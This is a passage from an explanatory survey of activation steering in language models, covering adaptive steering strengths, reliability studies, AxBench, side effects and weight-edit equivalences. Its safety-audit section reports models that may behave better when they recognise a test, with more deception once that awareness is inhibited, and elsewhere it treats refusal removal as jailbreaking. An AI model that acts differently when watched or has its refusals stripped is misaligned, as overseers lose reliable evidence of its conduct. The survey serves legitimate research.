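The same edit has a different strength in different units. In our example, subtracting (2, 0) is a strength of −1 if we use the vector as it is and −2 if we first scale it to length 1. It is also 1.8 standard deviations of the four example texts along that direction, and 77% of the length of (2.2, 1.4). Researchers use all of these units. They usually try several strengths and keep the one that changes the behaviour most without spoiling the text. This search is slow because the model has to write a set of answers at each strength and a judge has to rate them.

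In April 2026, Hsu and colleagues proposed to compute the strength from the activation itself. Their method, CLAS, keeps a fixed direction d for each layer and learns a "sensing vector" c:

h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

Here [h, 1] is the activation h with a 1 added at the end, which lets the strength include a constant. With d = (1, 0) and c = (−1, 0, 0), the strength is −2.2 for (2.2, 1.4) and 0 for (0, 1.4), so the edit removes the activation's component along d. With c = (0, 0, −2), the strength is −2 for every activation. CLAS learns c by gradient descent on ten examples of the desired output and applies the edit at every layer and token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took an average of 195 seconds per task, compared with 3,910 for the usual search.

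The table shows the percentage of successful answers, averaged over four models, for six of the eleven tasks. Each model answered 50 test prompts per task.

| Steer towards | Fixed strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Truthful answers | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| Answering harmful requests | 62.0 | 80.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0 | 94.5 |
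| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

A fixed strength is enough for sentiment, refusal and style, where the whole answer should shift in the same way. CLAS helps most on tasks where different parts of an answer need different treatment. It could make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative. CLAS also had the advantage of learning a separate strength for each layer, while the fixed method used one value for all layers. DSAS, which adapts to the input but scales all its gates by one shared value, did no better than a fixed strength on average.

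On Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS averaged 83.6% over all eleven tasks with directions taken from probes and 63.1% with random directions. Steering with the same kind of random direction but a fixed strength reached 24.7%. Much of the effect can therefore come from training the strength, so successful steering with CLAS is weak evidence that the direction represents the intended concept. Hsu and colleagues tested whether the directions represent the concept separately, by using them as probes. Directions from their preferred probing method averaged 95% accuracy across layers, compared with 69% for those learned by ReFT and 67% for random ones.

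### Choosing the direction

The earlier example of honesty mixed with formality showed how a direction can pick up an unwanted feature. In October 2026, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, proposed a way to filter such features out. It needs labelled texts for several concepts, not just the target. It first measures all activations from a common centre, the average of the concepts' means. It then computes

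A = S_target − r S_others

where each S is a matrix of the average squared distances from the centre along every direction, and r sets how heavily to penalise directions that the other concepts share. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target stands out most. The method keeps only the part of the target's average that lies along them.

Suppose the target's average is (2, 1), where the 1 comes from the topic of its example texts. The target's mean squared distances are 8 along the first axis and 2 along the second, the other concepts' are 3 and 20, and the cross terms are zero. With r = 1, the differences are 8 − 3 = 5 and 2 − 20 = −18. If we keep only the direction with the larger difference, which is the first axis, the steering vector becomes (2, 0).

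Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by drawing about 90% of the training texts from a single topic. This lowered an unfiltered direction's score from 0.565 to 0.306 on AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well a steered answer expresses a concept while staying fluent and relevant. The filtered direction scored 0.543, although the method received no topic labels.

In the main experiments, they added the vector at one layer and set its strength as a fraction of each token's activation length. On Gemma 2 9B, the combined TruthfulQA score was 79.5 without steering, 84.8 with CAA and 92.2 with the new method. A short instruction in the prompt lowered the score to 71.9. But on AxBench, prompting scored highest for Gemma, at 1.03 out of 2, compared with 0.84 for the new method and 0.48 for CAA. Wehner and colleagues had concluded from the earlier literature that representation engineering tends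 to control behaviour better than prompting. The AxBench result suggests that this depends on the task, and that prompting works well when the goal is easy to describe.

Researchers can also reuse a direction made for a different purpose. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., ICML workshop, 2026) tests whether vectors for general roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate can reduce sycophancy. A role vector is the model's average activation while playing the role minus its average as an ordinary assistant, scaled to length 1. These vectors were made without examples of sycophancy, although such examples were used to choose the strength. The paper compares them with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 questions labelled for sycophancy.

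The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user first states an opinion. Each question appeared with its two answers in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. Without steering, Gemma agreed with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen3 32B 84% of the time. Kelkar and colleagues added each vector at a middle layer and measured how far it shifted the log-odds from the agreeing answer to the other one. On average, the three role vectors had 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. But the Skeptic vector lowered Gemma's rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for CAA.

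Gemma provides better evidence than Qwen that the direction of the vector matters. On Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy, and the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The CAA vector was similarly close to its own random controls. On Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

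A model that disagrees with everything would also score well on this test, so a separate check presented Qwen with eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. A role's name is an unreliable guide to how its vector affects sycophancy. Agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably increase it. Adding the Scientist vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting it had that effect.

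### Steering in safety audits

Anthropic uses steering to check whether its models behave well only because they recognise a test. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated, both in "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations. According to Tim Hua, who discussed these experiments on the AI Alignment Forum, the researchers steered along features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Features related to evaluations had become more active during the later stages of training.

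Anthropic ran similar tests on later models, using vectors made from contrasting examples. Inhibiting evaluation awareness made Claude Mythos Preview behave slightly worse, and it increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 more than it had in earlier models. These models may behave better when they think someone is testing them, or the edit may have disturbed them in some other way. Comparing the edit with random vectors of the same strength, as Kelkar and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the newer Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

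Auditors also use steering to find out what drives a behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made emotion vectors from stories whose characters feel a particular emotion. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while adding vectors for negative emotions made them less common.

Anthropic has also planned to steer a model in normal use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the system card for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors among several safeguards, hidden from users, that would make the model less helpful for developing frontier AI. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguards within 48 hours and instead visibly switched users doing this work to an older model.

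## How reliable is steering, and what does it damage?

Most steering experiments report an average change over a set of test prompts. Even when that average effect is real and larger than a random vector's, steering can push many individual inputs the wrong way. It can also fail on prompts that differ from the vector's training examples, or change behaviours that nobody meant to change. To judge a steering vector, we therefore need to check for these problems as well as measure its average effect.

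### From averages to individual inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of steering on individual inputs. They made CAA vectors, which are built from pairs of multiple-choice answers, for 40 datasets and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets covered a chatbot's personality or attitudes, such as its willingness to accept changes to its goals.

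For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the seven differences. If the difference rises from −1 at strength −1 to 0.5 without steering and 2 at strength 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

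The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. An average can hide this. For example, if 60% of inputs move by 2 and 40% move by −1, the average is still 0.8.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although "A" and "B" each marked the target behaviour in half of the training questions, many vectors worked much better when the target answer had one particular letter. That letter differed between datasets. When the options were "Yes" and "No", steering usually worked better towards "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others.

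Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on new prompts, which added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer with the plain prompts usually stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But on average, steering was weaker under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the plain and new prompts. This is a limitation because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

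The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models (rank correlation 0.77), so whether steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour, or the questions used to define it, than on the model.

### Warning signs in the training data

If some behaviours are hard to steer in any model, it would help to identify them in advance. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build a CAA vector, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

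Activation differences that point in different directions across training examples are a warning sign that steering may be unreliable. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). CAA uses their average, (3, 0), as the steering vector. Each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with this average, where 1 would mean the same direction. The average is also shorter, with length 3 compared with 5 for each difference.

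The other warning sign is overlap between the two classes. We can project every activation onto the line through the two class means and compute the discriminability index:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means along the line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. In the earlier honesty example, the honest texts had first coordinates of 2 and 3, and the dishonest texts had 0 and 1. The means are 2 apart and each standard deviation is 0.5, so d′ = 4. If the standard deviations were 2, d′ would be 1 and the classes would overlap heavily.

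Across the 36 datasets, better agreement and better separation each correlated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study from the same project, reports that these rank correlations are statistically significant. It also measures the ratio of the typical length of a single difference to the length of the average difference. This ratio was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones. All these measures rank whole datasets, so a user can't use them to predict which inputs steering will move the wrong way.

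They are also a poor guide to building a better vector for a given behaviour. The longer study compared seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others. Instructions made the training differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering correspondingly more reliable.

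The study concludes that a single fixed shift is too simple for some behaviours. Alternatively, a good direction may exist that the difference in means misses. Logistic regression found directions that separated the classes with little overlap, even in the hard datasets, but this is weak evidence for a better direction because a classifier with more dimensions than examples can fit almost any labelling. These results all come from one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions.

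### AxBench

Multiple-choice scores may be weak evidence of whether steering works in ordinary writing, or whether it works better than simply asking the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

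For each concept, there were 72 training texts that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that didn't. In the detection test, a method has to recognise the concept in new texts. Some of these are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language-model judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

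score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a final score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the final score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to every question. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

The table gives averages over the four layers. A dash means that the test doesn't apply to the method.

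| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Zou and colleagues' LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
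| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Fixed vector trained on the desired text | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Simple supervised directions detect concepts as well as any other method in the table, but the task may be fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914. Prompting steers best, and most vectors score far lower. The gap was wider in the larger model. Prompting improved from about 0.7 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the difference in means scored at most 0.32 in either.

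ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. It does much better than the other single directions, and LoReFT does better still. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so AxBench doesn't show that editing activations is inherently weak. Training an edit on the desired text often helps, although the fixed vector in the table was also trained on such text and scored almost zero.

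A method can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. The linear probe is nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering vectors. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but left steering about the same.

Stronger steering also made every method worse at following instructions. The scores are therefore low partly because weak vectors don't express the concept and strong ones make the answer worse.

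### Later results on AxBench

Steering methods have since closed some of the gap with prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, the filtered vectors from Xenos and colleagues (see the previous section) came closer to prompting than plain CAA vectors did.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the automatic descriptions of their features are often poor. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled the features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on much of a post tagged "baseball" but rarely active on other posts. After removing rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

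On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in the original benchmark (about 0.6). Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than many of the original descriptions. The two sets of scores therefore aren't directly comparable. AxBench also starts with a concept and tests ways to steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features that have the clearest labels. They show that some SAE features steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind may not find a feature for it.

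Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave some answers a concept score of zero even though they expressed the concept. Some low AxBench scores may therefore be judging errors.

### Side effects

AxBench measures whether steering makes answers clumsy or irrelevant, but not whether it makes the model more sycophantic. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects like sycophancy. It steers a model to reduce refusals, hallucination or social bias, then tests the model on 18 datasets covering nine areas. The other areas include reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and social behaviours such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. The models are Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

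They use two measures, where "before" and "after" are a dataset's scores without and with steering:

effectiveness = average of (after − before) / (1 − before)

entanglement = √(average of (after − before)²)

Effectiveness covers the datasets for the target behaviour, and entanglement covers all the others. If steering raises a target score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so effectiveness is 0.5. If four other scores change by 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0, entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, about 0.16. Improvements count as much as losses of the same size because both are unintended.

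Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods. By default, they rejected settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Two methods based on the difference in means were usually the most effective against refusal and bias. One removes the activation's component along that direction, and the other, ACE, sets the component to its average for the contrasting examples. Results for hallucination were more modest.

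All five methods had substantial side effects. Scores on social behaviours fell most, by up to 76%. Removing refusals, which in practice means jailbreaking the model, also lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination made some models agree with left-leaning opinions less often, by up to 25%, and others more often, by up to 28%. Siu and colleagues don't claim to know what causes these changes. Since the same intervention can have opposite side effects in different models, users have to test each model separately.

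A test of general ability can miss such changes, for example when the model scores poorly even without steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a joy vector didn't reduce a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. But the model solved only 16% of them without steering, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The same vector raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the loss rose from about 1.73 to 2.13.

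### The best layer for reading may be a bad layer for steering

Wang and colleagues' paper is mainly about which layer to steer. Some researchers steer where a probe is most accurate, assuming that a concept is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in three models that accept text, sound and images. At each layer, they trained probes to recognise emotions and used a separate classifier to measure how much an emotion vector changed the model's writing. Layer numbers start at 0.

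| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen, adding a joy vector at layer 27 raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding one at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much. Adding joy vectors at four layers between 10 and 22 raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap, which compares those four layers together with layer 27 alone.

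A likely reason is that steering needs later layers to act on the change. Layer 27 is Qwen's last, so a vector added there can affect only the scores for the next token. Wang and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to earlier layers to see where the output word is determined. The target emotion word typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, a few layers after the layer where steering worked best. At that earlier layer, the emotion was already easy to read from the activations, but the model had not yet turned it into a choice of words.

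Probe accuracy is still somewhat useful. Its correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55. In Qwen, probe accuracy reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, so picking the earliest layer with a nearly perfect score would have found the best steering layer. This shortcut wouldn't have worked in MiniCPM, where the best reading layer came long before the best steering layer. However, steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers had no clear effect, which makes its result harder to interpret. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing steering directly at several layers, as Panickssery and colleagues did. The experiments covered only emotions, so other concepts may behave differently.

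### Errors that can be detected but not corrected

Choosing a better layer won't help if the direction has no causal effect on the behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering along a direction that detects wrong answers can also correct them. Seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion weights, answered 500 trivia questions. The best probe for each model predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73.

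Roy and colleagues then computed the difference in mean activations between right and wrong answers and added it at one layer, at the last token before the answer. They tried six strengths, up to three standard deviations in each direction, and none turned a wrong answer into a right one in any model.

They suggest that the direction may only accompany errors without causing them, or that the edit may have been too limited. A more basic problem is that a signal predicting a wrong answer doesn't contain the right one, and no general truthfulness vector can supply a fact the model never learned.

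This may be why Li and colleagues had more success in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Many TruthfulQA questions invite popular misconceptions, so a model may have learned both the true answer and the false one, and steering can make the true one more likely. Their edit was also much stronger and applied to many attention heads at every generated token.

The result of exactly zero is puzzling because Roy and colleagues also got it when the models sampled their answers at random, which should make a few wrong answers right by luck. Until someone repeats the experiment with random vectors and counts how many answers change at all, the result is weak evidence that correction is impossible.

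In the five models with at least 410 million weights, the probes also predicted errors less well than the model's confidence in its own output did. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.671 for the probe and 0.752 for confidence. But a probe can work before the model has written anything. Its AUROC for Qwen at that point was 0.630, which might be enough to trigger a search for documents, but not to decide which answers to trust.

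### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

These failures may come from crude methods, and the best-tested remedy is to find better directions. Xenos and colleagues' filter and Jørgensen and Hansen's labels both raised AxBench scores well above those of the original vectors. Because these scores are averages, we can't tell from them how many inputs steering still moves the wrong way. Changing the format of the training prompts produced new directions but didn't make steering more reliable.

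Another remedy is to adapt the steering strength to each input, as Hsu and colleagues' CLAS does. They counted successful answers one by one, which comes closer to testing reliability than measuring an average shift in scores. CLAS improved results on tasks such as truthfulness, but not on every task.

Adapting the steering strength to each activation doesn't by itself prevent side effects. Removing a direction adapts in this way and was among the most effective methods in *SteeringSafety*, but it still affected other behaviours. Braun and colleagues tested only fixed shifts, so they say they don't know whether their warning signs apply to adaptive methods.

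Some uses don't need reliable steering. Someone searching for ways to make a model misbehave may need only one success in many attempts. Jørgensen and Hansen think steering is less useful in products, because it is a form of "controlled damage", but that it can help researchers check what a feature represents. Their results support this use. When the judge rated only whether the concept was present, steering with their features did nearly as well as prompting.

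An average effect can also be enough in a safety audit. If inhibiting a model's awareness of being tested makes misbehaviour more common over thousands of conversations, the auditors have learned something, even if the model behaved better in some of them. But side effects matter more here than reliability. A vector that also weakens the model's moral judgement could cause the same increase. A comparison with random vectors wouldn't rule this out, because random vectors might not weaken moral judgement. The auditors would also have to measure what else the vector changes, as Siu and colleagues do.

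## When does editing activations amount to editing weights?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but some steering edits have exactly the same effect as a weight change, and others can only be approximated by one. This matters because an edit built into the weights needs no extra code while the model runs.

### Two exact cases

Many layers also add a constant bias c, so their output is u = Wa + c. Adding a steering vector v with strength m gives

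Wa + c + mv = Wa + (c + mv)

which is an ordinary layer with the bias c + mv. In our small network there is no bias, and the second layer turns a = (1, 2) into (1, −0.5). Adding v = (0, 1) to this output gives (1, 0.5), and so does giving the layer a bias of (0, 1). Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, therefore treat a steering vector as a special case of a parameter update. The weight matrix alone can't do this job, since it always turns a zero input into a zero output.

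The same works in the residual stream. The last matrix of a block's MLP adds its output directly to the stream, so adding a bias there shifts the stream by a constant vector. But the bias applies to every token, so it can't reproduce methods that edit only some tokens, such as CAA and conditional steering.

Removing a direction d of length 1 from a layer's output also has an exact equivalent:

Wa − d(dᵀWa) = (I − ddᵀ)Wa

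Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and I − ddᵀ is a projection matrix. We can multiply it into W once and then run the model normally. For d = (1, 0), the projection matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so W becomes the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). The output for (1, 2) is now (0, −0.5), which is the old output with its first coordinate set to zero.

To keep d out of the residual stream entirely, we apply the projection to every matrix and any bias that writes to the stream. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) lists the matrices as the token embedding, the attention output matrices and the last matrix of each MLP. The stream is the sum of what these matrices and biases write, so if none of them writes along d, the stream has no component along d.

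Multiplying ddᵀ by a number between 0 and 1 removes only part of the direction, and changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies it. Amplification only multiplies what is already there, so it can't create an absent feature.

Ostermann and colleagues list easy reversal as an advantage of steering, but building a projection into the weights makes the edit harder to reverse. We can undo an added bias by subtracting it, but we can't recover the erased first row of W from the new matrix, so undoing the projection requires a copy of the original.

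### Edits that depend on the activation

Both cases belong to a larger family. An edit is affine if it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector k. Applied to a layer's output, it gives

M(Wa + c) + k = (MW)a + (Mc + k)

so any affine edit can become part of the layer's weights and bias. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, call this weight absorption and use it for steering that adapts to each input.

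They start with a quadratic probe, whose score can contain squares and products of activations. To strengthen a concept, they move the activation in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Suppose the score for a single number x is 6x − x², which is highest at x = 3. Its rate of increase is 6 − 2x. With a steering strength of 0.25, the edit is

x′ = x + 0.25(6 − 2x) = 0.5x + 1.5

This edit moves every activation halfway to 3, so 1 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4. A steering vector would move both in the same direction. We can absorb the edit into the weights and bias that produce x by halving them, then adding 1.5 to the bias. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth probes, only those of degree two or lower give an edit that can be absorbed. The derivative of a cubic score contains x², so the edit is not affine.

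Whether an edit can be folded into the weights also depends on where it is made. LoReFT and CLAS make affine edits too, but to the residual stream. Part of the stream bypasses each block unchanged, and that path has no weight matrix to absorb M. Zhu and Khalili therefore conclude that editing the stream this way generally takes extra computation at run time.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B, using activations from one attention head. The quadratic probe's combined score for truthful and informative answers was 20.4, compared with 18.8 for the difference in means and 13.3 for a linear probe. When they froze the quadratic probe's edit at its average direction, the score fell to 13.5, so most of the probe's benefit came from adapting to each activation. But its gain over the difference in means was small, and its loss on ordinary text was higher (2.41 against 2.17). The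 advantage was clearer on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, where steering away from sycophancy reduced the sycophantic answer's lead in probability by 0.078, compared with 0.040 for CAA.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

Any later training can alter an edit made in the weights. Glass and colleagues built two edits into five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One suppressed refusal, and the other amplified a direction for brevity. They then trained every weight of the edited models, either by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows averages over the five models.

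| | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Tokens per answer when asked to be brief | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

About 0.1% of the supervised examples contained refusals, which was enough to bring back much of the behaviour. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table doesn't show that RLHF is gentler in general.

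Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even where refusal had largely returned. The models must have regained refusal in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. Checking that an edit is still present in the weights is therefore not enough to show that it still works. Someone steering at run time could instead compute a new vector after the fine-tuning.

### A gradient step as a shift in activations

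Training changes weights, but we can also describe its effect on activations. For one token, the gradient of W is g aᵀ, so a step of size r changes the matrix to W − r g aᵀ. If a new input gives the layer the activations b, its output changes by

−r g aᵀb = −r g (a · b)

The output moves along g, and the distance depends on how similar the new activations are to those from training. In the small network, a = (1, 2) and g = (0.5, −1). With r = 0.1, the effects are:

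| New activations b | a · b | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training input | 5 | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (−0.05, 0.1) |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

A gradient step on a weight matrix is thus a kind of steering, with −g as the vector and a strength that varies with the input. The gradient with respect to a bias is g, so a step on the bias shifts every output by −r g. This is ordinary steering with a constant vector, so training a steering vector by gradient descent is the same as training a bias.

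With several training tokens, the shifts add up:

−r [g₁(a₁ · b) + g₂(a₂ · b) + …]

The formula is exact for one plain gradient step in one layer. In a full network, the step also changes earlier layers, which changes b, and the signals g change from step to step. The question is therefore how closely steering can approximate a whole fine-tuning run.

### Where should an activation edit go?

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, study this approximation for small changes, keeping only first-order terms and ignoring products of two small changes. Their analysis concerns the type of MLP used in most recent language models:

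MLP(h) = W_d z, where z = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Two matrices, W_g and W_u, widen the input h. The function φ is non-linear, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and W_d narrows the result. A small change to all three matrices changes the output by approximately

(ΔW_d)z + W_d(Δz)

An activation edit before the MLP changes h, and therefore z, so it can imitate the second term but not the first. For example, if W_d writes nothing along some direction, no edit before the MLP can make it write there, but a change to W_d can. An edit after the MLP can supply both terms.

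Even editing the MLP's output misses part of what fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning also changes attention. Adila and colleagues therefore edit the residual stream after the whole block, where it includes the attention output and everything carried over from earlier blocks. In a Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the block's output. This is indirect evidence, because the MLP's share of the magnitude may differ from its share of the change that fine-tuning makes.

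For any input, there is a shift that makes the original model's activations match the fine-tuned model's exactly, namely the difference between the two. Such a shift is useful only if a simple function can compute it from the original activations. Adila and colleagues tried

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ reduces the activation to eight numbers and W₂ expands them again. They trained these two matrices at every layer on labelled examples. In the main comparison, φ did nothing, so the edit was linear.

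Across six benchmarks of reasoning and comprehension, the activation edit's average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trained parameters. LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as the activation edit. It was less accurate than the edit on the two models with about a billion weights but more accurate on Qwen3 4B, where LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points and the edit fell 0.9 points short. In a separate instruction-following test, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 11.0% for the linear edit and 11.5% for full fine-tuning.

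Adila and colleagues also trained a single constant vector for each layer, which is equivalent to changing a bias. Its average score was 1.7 to 4.7 points below that of full fine-tuning on the four models, so training biases alone can achieve much of the gain from full fine-tuning on these tasks.

The edited and fine-tuned models can have similar accuracy without computing the same function. These experiments also don't establish how much the location of the edit matters. Adila and colleagues applied LoReFT, which also edits the residual stream, at every layer, and it still scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning. At least some of that gap must come from the form of the edit or the way it was trained.

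### Functions that only one kind of edit can express

The two kinds of edit differ in how they can change the part of the stream that bypasses the MLP. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a block that computes x + ReLU(x), where x comes from the stream and ReLU(x) from the MLP. The output has a slope of 1 for negative x and 2 for positive x.

Suppose a block outputs x + ReLU(x), where x bypasses the MLP and ReLU(x) is the MLP's output. Fine-tuning only the MLP's output matrix can multiply ReLU(x) by any number, but it doesn't change the x term. This changes the slope for positive x and leaves the slope for negative x at 1. A linear activation edit after the block multiplies the whole sum, so the slope for positive x is always twice the slope for negative x.

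| Desired function | Slope for negative x | Slope for positive x | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | weights |
| 2x + 2 ReLU(x) | 2 | 4 | activations |
| 2x | 2 | 2 | both |

A more complicated activation edit, or fine-tuning in other layers, could get around these limits. The example is still a reason to train both kinds of edit together. Adila and colleagues found that the two then tended to learn the same directions, so they restricted the activation edit to directions that the weight edit didn't use.

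The joint method's practical gain was small. It scored highest outright in three of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The comparison included full fine-tuning and a LoRA setup with slightly more trained parameters than the joint method.

### Training weights to match steered activations

The methods so far either convert an edit exactly or train it for a task. Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) instead trains weights to imitate a chosen activation edit. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 because their strongest steering method was slow. That method runs each input with two opposite instructions, such as to be honest and to be dishonest, and uses the difference in activations as the steering vector. This tailors the vector to the input but requires extra passes through the model.

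LoRRA does this work during training. For each example, the original model supplies its normal activation r and the difference v between the two instructed runs. The target is

r + αv

where α sets the strength. A copy of the model with LoRA matrices on its attention weights then reads the same example without the special instructions. Training reduces the distance between its activation and the target at the tokens of the response. If r = (0.5, 1), v = (2, 0) and α = 1, the target is (2.5, 1). An adapted model that produces (2, 1) still has a distance of 0.5 to make up.

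The LoRA matrices are usually merged into the weights, after which they add no computation at run time. Unlike weight absorption, LoRRA is only approximate, but it allows v to depend on the input in any way. The adapted weights also reproduce any flaws in the target. For example, if the difference between the two instructions mixes honesty with formality, LoRRA will train both into the model.

### Task vectors

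Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, found that differences between weights can work much like steering vectors. They fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

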